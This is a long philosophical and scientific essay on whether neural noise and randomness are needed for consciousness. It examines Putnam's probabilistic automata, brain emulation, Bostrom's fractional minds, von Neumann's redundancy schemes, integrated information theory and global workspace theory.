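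People who emphasise the benefits of noise are often thinking of its causal role. The World Economic Forum's *Noise in the brain helps us think better* (2022), which features an Oxford research professor, compares the brain to a climate model. In this comparison, a noisy brain can have ideas that a noiseless one could not, just as a climate model needs random numbers to produce certain kinds of weather. This fits the replacement argument, because climate models normally get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator. Mogi, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, instead suggests that consciousness may accompany the ability to keep computing well despite noise, which would make noise an obstacle.

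The mathematician Peter Grindrod comes closer to denying that noise has any role in experience. In *On Human Consciousness*, Grindrod (2018) models the brain as many small, tightly connected groups of neurons, each of which can settle into one of several competing rhythms. He accepts that chemical fluctuations make real neurons unreliable, but argues that his deterministic model is enough for some aspects of consciousness to emerge. He also argues that no well-defined experience could depend on noise, because people can call such experiences to mind but cannot summon a particular random fluctuation.

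That is a good reason to doubt that a specific fluctuation makes coffee taste the way it does. It does not rule out a general background of noise that keeps the brain active enough to recall the taste. Grindrod's argument also covers only some experiences, because many, including most pains, cannot be summoned at will.

If the replacements preserve experience, then experience does not require indeterminism. Noise could still change experience, and a brain could still lose consciousness if someone removed its noise and put nothing in its place. The file still supplies irregular numbers, so the argument also leaves open whether experience requires irregular activity. Suppose doctors found that random electrical stimulation restored awareness in some unresponsive patients. This would be compatible with the argument, which implies that stimulation from a good pseudorandom generator would work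 equally well.

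## Functional accounts of mind when the parts are noisy

Replacing one source of noise with another preserves a mind only if the mind does not depend on the exact course its noise takes. Functionalists can express this idea with probabilistic automata. In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) used them to spell out his proposal that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. Each automaton has a table that gives the probabilities of each next state and movement. A Turing machine is the special case in which all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

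The table doesn't specify what the states are made of. Block's *What is functionalism* illustrates this with a deterministic two-state machine. Each time it receives a 1, it switches states, emitting "Odd" as it leaves the first and "Even" as it leaves the second. To be in the first state is just to be in whichever state has these relations to the input, the outputs and the other state.

The example of an imaginary animal shows what changes when the table contains probabilities. The animal is either resting or alert, and at each moment it hears either a rustle or nothing.

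| Present state | Sound | Chance of resting next | Chance of being alert next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | Silence | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Resting | Rustle | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Alert | Silence | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Alert | Rustle | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A functional copy of the animal must have the same probabilities, but it need not go through the same sequence of states. Over 1,000 rustles heard while resting, the original and the copy would each become alert about 700 times, give or take 14, but they would respond in the same way to only 58% of the rustles. A machine that became alert 500 times would not be a copy. A recording that ran through the original's states in order would not be a copy either, because it would continue unchanged if the rustles stopped.

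The right frequency is not quite enough either. A machine that became alert at the first seven of every ten rustles would have the right frequency, but anyone who kept count could predict what it would do next. Its behaviour depends on how many rustles it has heard, and the table has no states to record that number.

A pseudorandom generator also keeps a kind of count, but one that is much harder to detect. An animal that got its randomness from such a generator would fit a deterministic table with an enormous number of states, one for each condition the generator could be in. Putnam accepts that one system can realise many automata under different descriptions. Whether the two-state table is also true of this animal depends on what "probability" means. The table is true if probability means how often one state follows another, but if it means that nothing in the present determines the outcome,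 only an indeterministic animal could fit the table.

The first reading suits Putnam's purposes better. He argues that people recognise hunger or thirst in very different species by their behaviour, so the transition probabilities of these states must be similar across species, within wide limits. An observer can't tell from a thirsty octopus's behaviour whether its hesitations come from quantum chance or from chaos.

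Putnam's account therefore permits chance but gives it no special role. An organism that can feel pain needs something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage. Being a probabilistic automaton does not set such an organism apart, because everything is one under some description. Putnam remarks that a body with a soul could be one too. If a soul altered the odds of some brain events, as Beck and Eccles supposed that intentions do, the automaton's table of transition probabilities would include the altered odds.

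### Whether a program could fix an exact experience

A table for a real brain would have to leave out a lot, and some critics doubt that it could do so safely. In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean examines the claim that a computer small enough to fit on Earth could simulate a brain in real time and have the same conscious experience as that brain. The simulation would have to ignore most of the brain's physical detail, and McLean argues that it would also have to be "causally closed", meaning that its earlier states would be enough to predict its later ones without that detail. He accepts that closure comes in degrees, but thinks brains have less of it than people expect.

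One of his reasons is evolutionary. Computers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines. A brain only has to run one mind, and the separation uses extra energy. McLean says that chips built more like brains can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors. Natural selection also tends to reuse whatever is already there, like a hurried programmer who adds a feature by changing lines all over the code.

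McLean's other reason is that many physical details affect when neurons fire. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between brain cells and helps regulate the release of transmitter inside neurons. It breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing. A simulation that included ATP would need to include whatever affects ATP, such as temperature and the state of ion channels, and McLean thinks it would soon be too large to run.

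Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied with an example. The manager of a block of flats tosses a coin to decide whether to set the thermostat to 20°C or 20.1°C. The setting slightly changes the temperature of a tenant's brain, so a few synapses release transmitter differently. The difference grows until the tenant is thinking different thoughts, and perhaps has a good idea in only one case. Yet the tenant is the same person with the same kind of mind either way. Byrnes thinks functionalists claim only that a simulation would have the same kind of experience, not that it would think the same thoughts in the same order forever.

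The growth he describes is realistic, given how strongly the cortex amplified single spikes in London and colleagues' experiments. The exact version of the claim requires a simulation to match a brain thought for thought, a standard so demanding that in this case the tenant's own brain would fail it whenever someone adjusted the heating.

McLean replied that he was arguing against something close to the exact version, because functionalists often describe the mind as the brain's software. If an experience is a program, he argued, every detail of the experience should be in the program. But a functionalist can distinguish a program from a run of it. The rules of chess do not include the moves of any particular game, and an afternoon's thoughts may likewise depend on the run as well as the program.

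### What a random calculation needs from its numbers

In comments collected in *All of EuanMcLean's Comments + Replies*, the two continued the argument by discussing Monte Carlo calculations, which use random numbers to estimate an answer. A simple one estimates pi by throwing imaginary darts at a square that contains a quarter of a circle. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 give the position of each dart. About 78.5% land inside the curve, and multiplying that fraction by four gives the estimate. With 10,000 darts, the estimate is usually within about 0.02 of pi, whichever random numbers the program uses.

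Byrnes asked McLean to imagine a more complicated calculation of this type, whose exact answer is 8.00. The program returns 7.98 with one seed and 8.01 with another, both good answers. Then someone replaces every random number with 0.5, the average, and the program returns 942.

The darts show how this can happen. If both numbers are always 0.5, every dart lands on the same spot inside the curve, and the estimate of pi is 4. Patterns can also cause errors, as Byrnes pointed out. If the second number always equals the first, the darts fall along a diagonal, about 71% of them land inside the curve, and the estimate is 2.83. A system can therefore need noise, and need it to have no pattern, without needing any particular noise.

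McLean had suggested testing whether fluctuations matter by replacing them with their average. He agreed that the calculation was a good counterexample, then distinguished three possibilities using the example of a brain whose temperature varies between 38°C and 39°C.

- A simulation might work with the temperature fixed at 38.5°C.
- It might need a temperature that varies at random within the range, in which case a pseudorandom generator would do.
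- It might go badly wrong even with random variation, because the real fluctuations contain systematic patterns that the mind uses.

McLean said that random noise was not his concern and that only the third possibility would support his argument. If it is correct, the fluctuations carry information the brain needs, so they are not noise. The two writers therefore agree about noise but disagree about how much apparent noise is signal.

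That is a question for neuroscience, and McLean's evidence for the third possibility is indirect. He argues that so many mechanisms might matter that at least one probably does. Seth Herd, who says he has worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, objected that a mind that depended on all these interactions would be so fragile that people would lose consciousness in a magnetic field or whenever their body salts were slightly off balance. This is a good objection to the idea that consciousness itself depends on fine detail, but a weaker one to the idea that some detail shapes what an experience is like, since a person could lose that detail without passing out.

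In a later post, *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, Byrnes argues that algorithms can include randomness and continuous quantities, so finding either in the brain does not show that it runs no algorithm. About 0.2% of the neurons in the central nervous system detect light, drive muscles or otherwise interact directly with the world outside that system. Byrnes thinks a fast enough computer with the right program could in principle replace the other 99.8%, and the person would be just as competent. He points out that no computer could replace the cells of a lung in this way. He limits the claim to competence and leaves consciousness for another work. One commenter added that a computer might match the brain's inputs and outputs while working in a completely different way.

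Byrnes observes that suppressing noise in chips uses a lot of energy, though it makes them easier to program. This suggests that evolution may have tolerated noise in brains because removing it would have taken too much energy, whether or not the noise did anything useful.

### Noise in an emulated brain

The most detailed plans for copying a mind come from work on whole brain emulation, a proposed technology for running a model of one person's brain on a computer, based on a fine-grained scan. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg published a roadmap for it in 2008. In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) accepts much of their philosophy of mind but thinks they underestimate noise.

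Bostrom and Sandberg argue that a digital computer can represent the brain's continuously varying quantities, such as voltages, closely enough because noise already blurs them. The computer has gaps between the values it can store, but if noise makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2 millivolts, storing it to the nearest thousandth of a millivolt loses hardly anything that the neuron could have used.

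Shores answers this "argument from noise" with an "argument for noise". He cites 1991 experiments by A. F. Murray in which noise in analogue circuits helped a neural network learn. Shores concludes that digitally simulated noise might be inadequate, because analogue noise gives neurons an infinite range of configurations to explore.

The experiments do not support that conclusion, because Murray compared analogue noise with digital rounding, not with digital noise. Suppose that learning requires a connection to become stronger by 0.001 at each step, but the computer stores strengths in steps of 0.01. Every change rounds to zero, so the connection's strength never changes. In a noisy analogue circuit, the fluctuations average out over time and the small changes add up. A digital computer can get the same benefit by rounding up at random one time in ten, which makes the average change correct,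 and a pseudorandom generator is sufficient for this.

Shores is also concerned with the type of noise. He cites findings that the brain's irregularities resemble 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. He connects this with what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called wild randomness, where extreme events are much more common than a bell curve predicts and each event affects later ones. Shores suspects such randomness would be hard to simulate.

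A program can approximate 1/f noise with ten simulated dice. It rerolls the first die at every step, the second at every other step, the third at every fourth step, and so on, and adds up the numbers showing. Programmers can generate extreme events just as easily. The wildest kinds of randomness Mandelbrot described have infinite variance, but a neuron's voltage cannot, because it stays within a range of roughly a tenth of a volt.

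A real brain's next fluctuation depends partly on earlier ones, so an emulation that drew an unrelated random number at every moment would have the wrong probabilities. It would need extra states to keep track of earlier fluctuations, which a longer table could include.

Even an emulation with perfect noise would soon behave differently from the original person. Shores compares it to a copy of a slot machine. If the copy always gave the same results as the original, we could use it to predict the original. To be as unpredictable as the original, the copy would have to produce different results. Shores suggests that an emulated person might likewise become so different from the original that they would be someone else.

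Bostrom and Sandberg accept that noise rules out an exact match, but they still expect the emulation to have meaningful brain states, and they suggest giving it pseudorandom noise. The thermostat case supports them, because noise would make the emulation differ from the original as the tenant at 20.1°C differs from the tenant at 20°C. If that difference does not make the tenant a different person, noise alone would not make the emulation a different person from the original. There may be other reasons to call an emulation a new person, but they concern copying and would apply even to a brain without noise.

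### A lucky run on an unreliable computer

Noise can also make a machine fail to do what its program requires. Bostrom considered this in an argument about how much experience a system has. He first argued that two identical brains would have two experiences, not one shared experience, because copying a brain in severe pain seems to add to the world's suffering. On this view, experience comes in quantities, and he asked whether a quantity could be less than one.

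Bostrom assumed that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and then imagined building the computer from unreliable parts. An AND gate, a basic component of computers, should output 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Bostrom's probabilistic gate gives the correct output 99% of the time, whatever its inputs, and the wrong output the other 1%.

A computer made of such gates will usually go wrong quickly. The chance that 100 operations in a row are all correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 operations it is about one in 23,000. In a lucky run, though, the computer does exactly what a reliable one would have done. Bostrom distinguishes three ways this could happen.

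| How the gates work | What happens in the lucky run | Whether the program really runs |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable core, which a chance device sometimes disables | The chance device never interferes | Yes |
| The same | The device interferes, but happens to give the right outputs | No, chance only imitates the program |
| No core, just a probability for each output | Every output happens to be right | To some degree |

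The first two are easy to confuse from the outside. In another of Bostrom's examples, each gate follows its rule 95% of the time and otherwise picks an output at random. If a random pick is right half the time, about 8% of runs of 100 operations will be correct throughout, but only 0.6% will be free of malfunctions. So in most of the runs that look perfect, at least one gate will have malfunctioned and picked the right output by chance.

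Bostrom's main argument concerns gates with no reliable core. He imagines a series of computers, starting with one whose gates never err and ending with one whose gates give outputs unrelated to their inputs. In each computer, the gates happen to give the right outputs throughout a run. The first computer certainly runs the program and the last certainly doesn't. It is implausible that experience vanishes suddenly along the series, say when the gates go from 83% to 82% reliable. Nor does it seem to vanish bit by bit, with the sounds disappearing before the colours, because the unreliability affects every part of the program equally. Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly. A computer somewhere in the series might have 0.85 of a mind. It would have less experience than a whole mind, but that experience would be no fainter or vaguer.

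Bostrom mentions an alternative, which is that in the intermediate cases there is no fact about whether the program runs. This seems more cautious. The series of computers shows that running a program has no sharp boundary, but this is common with vague concepts, and a village can gradually become a town without ever being 0.6 of a town. However, pain does not seem vague in the same way, since it is hard to imagine there being no fact about whether something hurts. He suggests treating the fractions as a more precise replacement for the ordinary concept of a mind, one that future engineers might need if they had to weigh the suffering of such machines.

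Anyone who accepts fractional amounts of experience has to decide what the fraction depends on. If it depended on the probability that the whole run is free of failures, a mind that needed a thousand trillion operations would have practically no experience even if each gate failed only once in a trillion operations, because about a thousand failures would be likely. Bostrom avoids this result by tying the amount to the reliability of the components. People who share Maudlin's view that experience depends only on what actually happens would reject the fractions altogether, because all the computers in the series do the same things during their lucky runs.

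### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers can make a computer with noisy gates more reliable by having several gates do the same operation and accepting the majority's answer. If three gates each err 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two err together, which has a chance of about 0.03%. The chance of completing 1,000 operations without an error rises from 0.004% with one gate per operation to 74% with three and about 99% with five.

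These figures assume that the gates err independently and that the vote counter never errs. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) deals with the harder problem in which every part can fail. If the vote counter also errs 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong about 1.03% of the time, slightly worse than with a single gate.

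His solution, multiplexing, carries each signal on a bundle of lines instead of a single line. The bundle stands for 1 if nearly all its lines carry a 1, and for 0 if very few do. After each operation, the machine shuffles the lines and sorts them into groups of three, and many voters working in parallel take a vote in each group. Suppose 10% of the lines are wrong and the voters err 1% of the time. One round of voting reduces the share of wrong lines to 3.7%, and a second reduces it to 1.4%. The share never reaches zero, but in a bundle of thousands it is extremely unlikely that most of the lines will be wrong at once. Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarise the result in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, writing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero.

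The voting has to continue throughout the computation. Information stored anywhere in such a machine decays unless something actively maintains it, so reliable computation requires a great many parts working in parallel (Gács 1986).

It also requires fairly reliable parts. Voting in groups of three stops working once the voters err more than one time in six, because each round then adds more errors than it removes. Synapses that transmit a signal only half the time are well outside that limit. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch recalls that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

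Brains may avoid this problem by using the combined activity of many neurons instead of treating each one as a gate with a right answer. The output of one of the threshold units described earlier is little help in telling whether its input is 0.9 or 0.7. Among 100 such units with independent noise, about 31 fire when the input is 0.9, give or take 5, and about 7 fire when it is 0.7, give or take 3. A cell that counted the spikes would hardly ever confuse the two inputs. London and colleagues think the cortex uses this sort of rate code. Counting would help less if the units' noise were correlated.

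### Errors and probabilities that belong to the program

Von Neumann described error as "an essential part of the process" he was studying, as important to the design as the intended logic. He still called it error because his machines were supposed to carry out a deterministic plan. Bostrom's gates are unreliable in the same sense, since the 1% of outputs that deviate are mistakes because the program specifies an AND gate.

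In Putnam's scheme, the same 1% could be part of the program. A table that gives the gate a 0.99 chance of one output and a 0.01 chance of the other describes it perfectly. A run with the less likely output follows that table as faithfully as any other run, so implementing the table doesn't depend on luck. Likewise, the imaginary animal makes no mistake on the 30% of occasions when it keeps resting after a rustle.

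Whether brain noise could reduce the amount of experience therefore depends on which description of the brain matters for experience. If the mind is a deterministic program that neurons carry out badly, Bostrom's reasoning suggests people might have somewhat less than one mind each. If the mind is a probabilistic automaton, the neurons may be carrying it out exactly. Bostrom's argument gives no reason to prefer the first description, and the second has an advantage under Putnam's definition, which requires a description to be true. A table of probabilities containing only zeros and ones is not strictly true of any physical device, because even the best chip has a tiny chance of error.

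Reliability also depends on the scale at which the tissue is described. A table for a single threshold unit has to include its 31% chance of firing. A table for a group of 100 units, with one state for "many firing" and another for "few firing", would contain probabilities very close to 0 and 1. A defender of fractional minds would have to explain which scale determines the fraction.

Part of Bostrom's puzzle remains in Putnam's scheme. Suppose being in pain requires a certain table, and an engineer slowly changes one entry in a machine's table from 0.7 to 0.2. At some stage the machine no longer has the right table, but there is no obvious point at which the pain would stop. Putnam's "wide" limits on how similar two species must be allow for some difference but do not specify how much. The same problem would arise if the engineer changed something unrelated to probability, such as gradually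 weakening the machine's preferences. The puzzle arises because a system can match a description more or less closely, and noise is only one way of matching it less closely.

### Consciousness as a response to noise

In all these accounts, noise is either something a mind can tolerate or one of the probabilities in its table. Mogi (2026), in *Noise Robustness and Conscious Supremacy*, gives it a larger role. He proposes that consciousness evolved, at least in part, as a way to compute robustly despite noise. If he is right, noise was one of the evolutionary pressures that led to consciousness.

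Mogi contrasts the untidy firing of millions of neurons with the apparent perfection of what people experience, such as the redness of red or the sweetness of chocolate. He argues that noise makes a neuron's activity practically invisible to another neuron a few synapses away, so the brain needs some way to keep distant regions working together. He uses the term "conscious supremacy" for computations that brains can do in a practical time and conventional computers cannot, though doing so is not mathematically impossible. He proposes flexible attention and coping with new situations as possible examples.

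Mogi suggests two mechanisms for coping with noise, partly by analogy with error correction in quantum computers. One is to spread information across many neurons, so that no single failure can destroy it. The other is to sort continuous activity into a limited number of distinct categories, so that small disturbances don't change the category. A neuron's threshold does this for a single spike, and Mogi thinks the felt qualities of experience may do something similar for whole patterns of activity. For example, a tomato still looks red despite small fluctuations in the cells that respond to it.

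Both mechanisms are common in machines that nobody considers conscious. A compact disc stores music as ones and zeros and spreads each short passage over a stretch of the track, so a player can fill in what a small scratch destroys. Von Neumann's bundles also use both. Robustness to noise therefore cannot be sufficient for consciousness, and Mogi needs a more specific account of how brains achieve it. He acknowledges that the mechanism is unclear and that critics could say his proposal adds nothing to existing models of spiking neurons. He also allows that consciousness might arise from noiseless processes, or in a simulated noisy system running on ordinary processors. His hypothesis is about why consciousness evolved and does not make noise necessary for it.

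Researchers could test Mogi's account of how computation adapts to noise by training artificial networks with different amounts of internal noise and checking whether the noisier ones develop codes that are more widely spread and more sharply divided into categories. This would not test the connection with experience, because that requires subjects who can report what they are aware of.

Suppose volunteers judge which way a briefly shown arrow points, and a pattern shown straight afterwards sometimes keeps them from being aware of the arrow. The experimenters adjust the arrows until the volunteers are right 75% of the time both when they report seeing the arrow and when they say they are guessing. They then add noise to the visual cortex with weak, random electrical stimulation. Mogi's hypothesis suggests that accuracy should fall less for the arrows people see, perhaps to 72%, compared with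 60% for the others. An equal fall would count against the hypothesis. A smaller fall for the arrows people see would need careful checking, because those arrows may produce stronger signals in the brain, and strong signals withstand noise whether or not anyone is aware of them.

Habits already raise a difficulty, because they are among the most robust things people do, yet James observed that consciousness fades as an action becomes a habit. Practised typists can type accurately while thinking about something else, and paying attention to each finger often makes them worse. Mogi could reply that consciousness is most useful for handling new situations, which is on his list, and that a habit is what remains once the problem has been solved. If so, the advantage for arrows that people see should be largest in the first few sessions and shrink with practice.

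## What theories of consciousness imply about noise

Putnam's tables can describe any system, so they do not show which systems have experiences. Theories of consciousness address that question, and noise plays very different roles in them. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, deserves the most attention here because people can calculate its answer, at least for very small systems.

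Tononi starts from features that he thinks every experience has, such as being specific (this one and no other) and unified (nobody sees the left half of a room separately from the right half). He asks what a physical system would have to be like to account for these features. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current mathematics, which begins with a table of probabilities like Putnam's. In principle, an investigator would fill in the table by putting the system into each state in turn and seeing what follows.

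### What noise does to the score

Intrinsic information measures how strongly a system's present state selects one particular next state. Albantakis and colleagues calculate it as

p × log₂(p/q)

Here p is the probability of the next state given the present one, and q is the average probability of that next state across all possible present states. The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability above that average. The p in front lowers the score when other next states remain possible. The calculation covers every possible next state and keeps the highest score. A similar formula measures how strongly the present state points to a particular previous state.

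The simplest example is a unit that copies another unit's state, which is either 0 or 1. If the original's state is unknown, each result has a probability of one half, so q is 0.5.

| Chance of a correct copy (p) | Calculation | Intrinsic information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × log₂(2) | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 × log₂(1.98) | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × log₂(1.8) | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × log₂(1) | 0 |

If a connection copies correctly 50% of the time, the original has no influence on the copy. A connection that copies correctly only 10% of the time scores 0.76, the same as one that is correct 90% of the time, because it usually produces the opposite state.

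These figures illustrate one component of the theory, not the full measure of consciousness. Next, to calculate integrated information, written φ, the investigator finds the system's weakest point, replaces the connections there with noise, and measures how much less strongly the whole system selects its next state. If nothing changes, the parts do not form a whole. When several overlapping sets of units have some integrated information, only the set with the most can be conscious. The amount of consciousness, written Φ, is a sum over the causes and effects of the groups of units within that set and the ways these causes and effects overlap.

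Noise lowers intrinsic information more in a larger system, because the formula concerns the next state of all the units together. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) calculated the intrinsic information of four reliable units as 4. When they made one unit noisy, so that it entered its expected state 60% of the time and the opposite state 40% of the time, the score fell to 1.95. Three reliable copying units would score 3 by themselves, so adding a unit this noisy can lower a system's score.

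The effect also limits how large a noisy system can grow before its intrinsic information falls. Suppose that units form a ring and each copies the one before it. If each copy is 90% reliable, intrinsic information peaks at about 3 bits, with nine or ten units. With 100 units it is 0.002 bits, because the copies are very unlikely to all be correct. If each copy is 99% reliable, a ring of 100 units has 36 bits. Albantakis and colleagues give φ as 1.74 for a ring of six units with copies about 98% reliable. The same calculation gives 2 for perfect copies and about 0.9 for copies that are 90% reliable.

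This seems to be a problem for brains, because their synapses often fail. Albantakis and colleagues say that neurons probably interact in a nearly deterministic way when background conditions are well controlled, but this is hard to reconcile with London and colleagues' estimate that a typical input causes an extra spike only about 2% of the time. A better defence is that the relevant units may be groups of neurons, since a group can be reliable even if its members are not, as with the group of 100 threshold units. The theory considers descriptions at every scale and selects the one with the highest φ. Within the theory, this rule also determines which scale matters for a system's reliability, a question that Bostrom's discussion of fractional minds left open. Nobody can apply the rule to a brain, however, because a full analysis is feasible only for a few units.

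Low noise is not enough for a high score. Marshall and colleagues also tested a deterministic version of their four units in which two units followed the same rule. Two different past states could then lead to the present one, and the score for selecting a cause fell from 4 to 1.5.

### Whether the theory needs some real chance

More recent work suggests that less noise is not always better. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025) adds the requirement that a system have a range of states available to it as well as favouring one of them. These requirements conflict, because a connection that always copies correctly leaves no alternative, while one that copies correctly half the time favours nothing. Mayner and colleagues conclude that consciousness requires a trade-off between the two.

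In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) apply this to the smallest units in nature. Each must have some chance of entering a different state, whatever input it receives from other units. They conclude that the theory requires some fundamental indeterminism. If they are right, the perfectly deterministic networks that have a high Φ in the 2023 paper can only be idealisations.

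Chance plays a much smaller role here than in irruption theory. Some alternative must have a probability above zero, but this does not imply that a noisier brain is more conscious than a quieter one. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, the matter in a laptop is indeterministic too, so the requirement does not distinguish laptops from brains. Tononi and colleagues also deny that chance makes people free. In their view, freedom depends on consciously considering alternatives and choosing for reasons, and a choice can be free even if someone could predict it perfectly.

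The theory complicates the argument that a stored file can replace a source of noise. When Albantakis and colleagues calculate a system's effects, they treat everything outside it as fixed. A unit's next state is therefore certain if a stored number is about to reach it from outside, but uncertain if the randomness arises inside the unit. As a result, two networks that fire identically could have different amounts of consciousness. The network with the file could have more, so this difference does not support the view that experience needs a large element of chance.

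### Why a conventional computer scores low

Proponents of integrated information theory think that a conventional computer, though extremely reliable, has almost no consciousness whatever program it runs, because of how its parts are connected.

Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three devices that open a tollgate after eight coins. Each device has three units and steps through eight internal states without noise. The devices behave identically but are wired differently. One has a Φ of 21.01 and another has 3.64. In the third, one unit influences the other two but they do not influence it, so the three do not form a whole and φ is zero. Albantakis and colleagues add that a network without feedback can reproduce the behaviour of any conscious system built from parts with distinct states, but would experience nothing.

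Tononi and colleagues make a similar comparison between a network of four logic gates, which forms a single whole, and a programmable computer with 117 gates that can simulate it. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Parts such as its clock and memory registers have some integrated information, but the amount doesn't depend on which network the computer is simulating. Adding a quantum random number generator would not join these parts into a whole.

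Being made of silicon doesn't rule out consciousness either. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) draws the same conclusion about neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate neurons. Under integrated information theory, unlike in Kleiner and Ludwig's argument, the reliability that engineers achieve is mostly an advantage, and a chip with different wiring could benefit from it.

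The theory could also be changed to measure Φ in a program's abstract organisation instead of in the hardware, as in a possible version described in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). A simulated brain could then score as highly as a real one. The effect of a pseudorandom generator would depend on whether the description of the program included the generator's internal state. If it did, the generator would be another deterministic part of the program. If it didn't, the generator's output would count as noise and tend to lower the score.

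### Bari's objection

Bari (2021), in *A Neuronal Noise Critique of Integrated Information Theory*, argues that the theory has to change because it penalises noise, despite evidence that neural noise is useful. He cites a simulation by Engel and colleagues in which a network with random variation in its decisions learned to sort things into categories, while a network without it failed. He also cites evidence that too much noise may impair memory and recognition, and concludes that brains need an intermediate amount.

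Bari was writing about an earlier version of the theory, but the penalty remains in the current one. His argument conflates learning with experience. Engel's simulation measured whether each network learned categories and could not show whether either felt anything. Noise could make a brain better at learning and slightly less conscious at the same time, which would be surprising but not contradictory.

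Noise during learning can also leave lasting changes in a network's connections. It might help a brain develop specialised, closely connected regions with a high Φ, while slightly lowering Φ whenever it is present. Bari also treats the brain's ability to combine sights and sounds as evidence that noise increases information integration. But in Tononi's theory, integration means that a system's parts constrain one another as a whole, which is different from combining sensory evidence well.

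Noise can raise the formula's score when it lets a weak signal have an effect. Suppose that one of the threshold units described earlier receives an input of 0.9 when its neighbour is on and 0.7 when it is off. Without noise, the unit never fires, so its neighbour has no effect on it and the intrinsic information is zero. With the usual noise, the unit fires 31% of the time when the neighbour is on and 7% when it is off, and the formula gives about 0.2 bits. Removing the noise and lowering the threshold to 0.8 would raise the score much further, to 1 bit.

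Bari's evidence would matter more if high Φ were supposed to explain why some brains work well. Tononi and colleagues suggest that natural selection for integration may have helped consciousness grow. If noise lowers integration but improves learning, selection would favour a compromise between integration and learning. That compromise might limit Φ in real brains, but it would not show that Φ is the wrong measure of experience.

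Earlier measures of integration gave noise a more positive role than the current one does. Kraikivski points out that one of them used the average mutual information between two halves of a network, which is how much the activity of one half reveals about the other. He says noise can increase this information, and he sees this as a direct link between noise and conscious perception. Two halves that never change reveal nothing about each other, so a measure of this kind requires some variation. The current measure is instead based on what would happen if the network started in each possible state, including states it never enters.

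In integrated information theory, an almost silent network can have a high Φ. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with five units and a Φ of 22.26. Turning one unit off lowers Φ only slightly, because the unit could still turn on and affect the others. Fixing it so that it can never turn on reduces Φ to 3.35. They suggest that a brain in working order might experience "pure presence" while almost inactive. If they are right, experience does not require irregular activity.

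### Noise at the threshold of a global workspace

Global workspace theory implies that noise can affect what people become conscious of. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene and other neuroscientists later refined it. On this theory, many specialised brain processes work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that the processes for speech, memory and action can all use it.

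In Dehaene's version, a broadcast starts abruptly once activity passes a threshold. The threshold unit can serve as a rough model, with the same threshold and noise as before. If a faint picture produces activity of 0.9, it will reach the workspace on about 31% of trials, so a volunteer would report seeing the same picture on some trials and not on others. If activity without any picture is 0.5, noise will push it past the threshold on about 0.6% of trials, and the volunteer may briefly see something that is not there.

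Noise here helps determine whether a broadcast happens, but the information is conscious because it is widely available. Suppose a noiseless brain received a slightly brighter picture, which produced activity of 1.1 and passed the threshold. If the resulting broadcast were the same as one that noise had triggered, the theory would give no reason to think the experiences differed. The false alarm would also be a real experience, though a mistaken one, if it spread through the brain in the same way.

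Many supporters of the theory are functionalists, so they can accept that a deterministic machine with a workspace might be conscious. The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum developed the Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model inspired by the theory, in which pieces of information compete to be broadcast. One version uses probabilities. Sigawi, Hamtzany and colleagues (2024), in *The Constrained Disorder Principle May Account for Consciousness*, report a proposal to replace its random sequences with pseudorandom generators that need only a random seed. This fits the role of noise in the theory, since the competition needs some way to pick a winner but does not need quantum events for that.

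### Variability within limits

Yaron Ilan and his colleagues give disorder a much larger role. Their constrained disorder principle holds that natural systems need a certain amount of disorder, within limits that keep changing. They argue that living things, which have to adapt to unpredictable surroundings, need wider limits than machines. Applied to the brain, the principle implies that consciousness may fade if activity becomes too regular or too disordered.

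Most of the evidence that Sigawi and colleagues cite is correlational. They point out that measures of the complexity of brain activity tend to fall in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, and that heart rate varies less in patients with reduced consciousness. But anaesthetics change many things at once, including how well distant brain regions communicate, and any of these changes might explain the loss of consciousness. Variable activity is also not necessarily noise, as the model of mouse visual cortex showed.

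In one study that Sigawi and colleagues cite, comatose patients' brain responses to sounds were as variable as those of healthy people, which is evidence against their principle. They suggest that these patients may have had highly variable random activity. That might be right, but it means the principle can attribute unconsciousness to either too little variability or too much. The principle would be much easier to test if its proponents specified the limits before looking at the patients. Researchers could then try to make brain activity more regular without changing its average level or the connections between regions, and see whether people lost awareness.

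The paper is also not critical enough of some of its sources. It reports that mental effort can make physical random-event generators produce patterns, a claim from parapsychology that few physicists accept.

Even if the principle is correct, adding noise to a computer would not make it conscious, as Sigawi and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a computer can tolerate only a little disorder before it malfunctions and cannot keep adjusting its own limits as an organism does. In their account, disorder is therefore necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The ability to regulate disorder seems to matter more than the disorder itself, but they do not explain why regulating it should produce experience.

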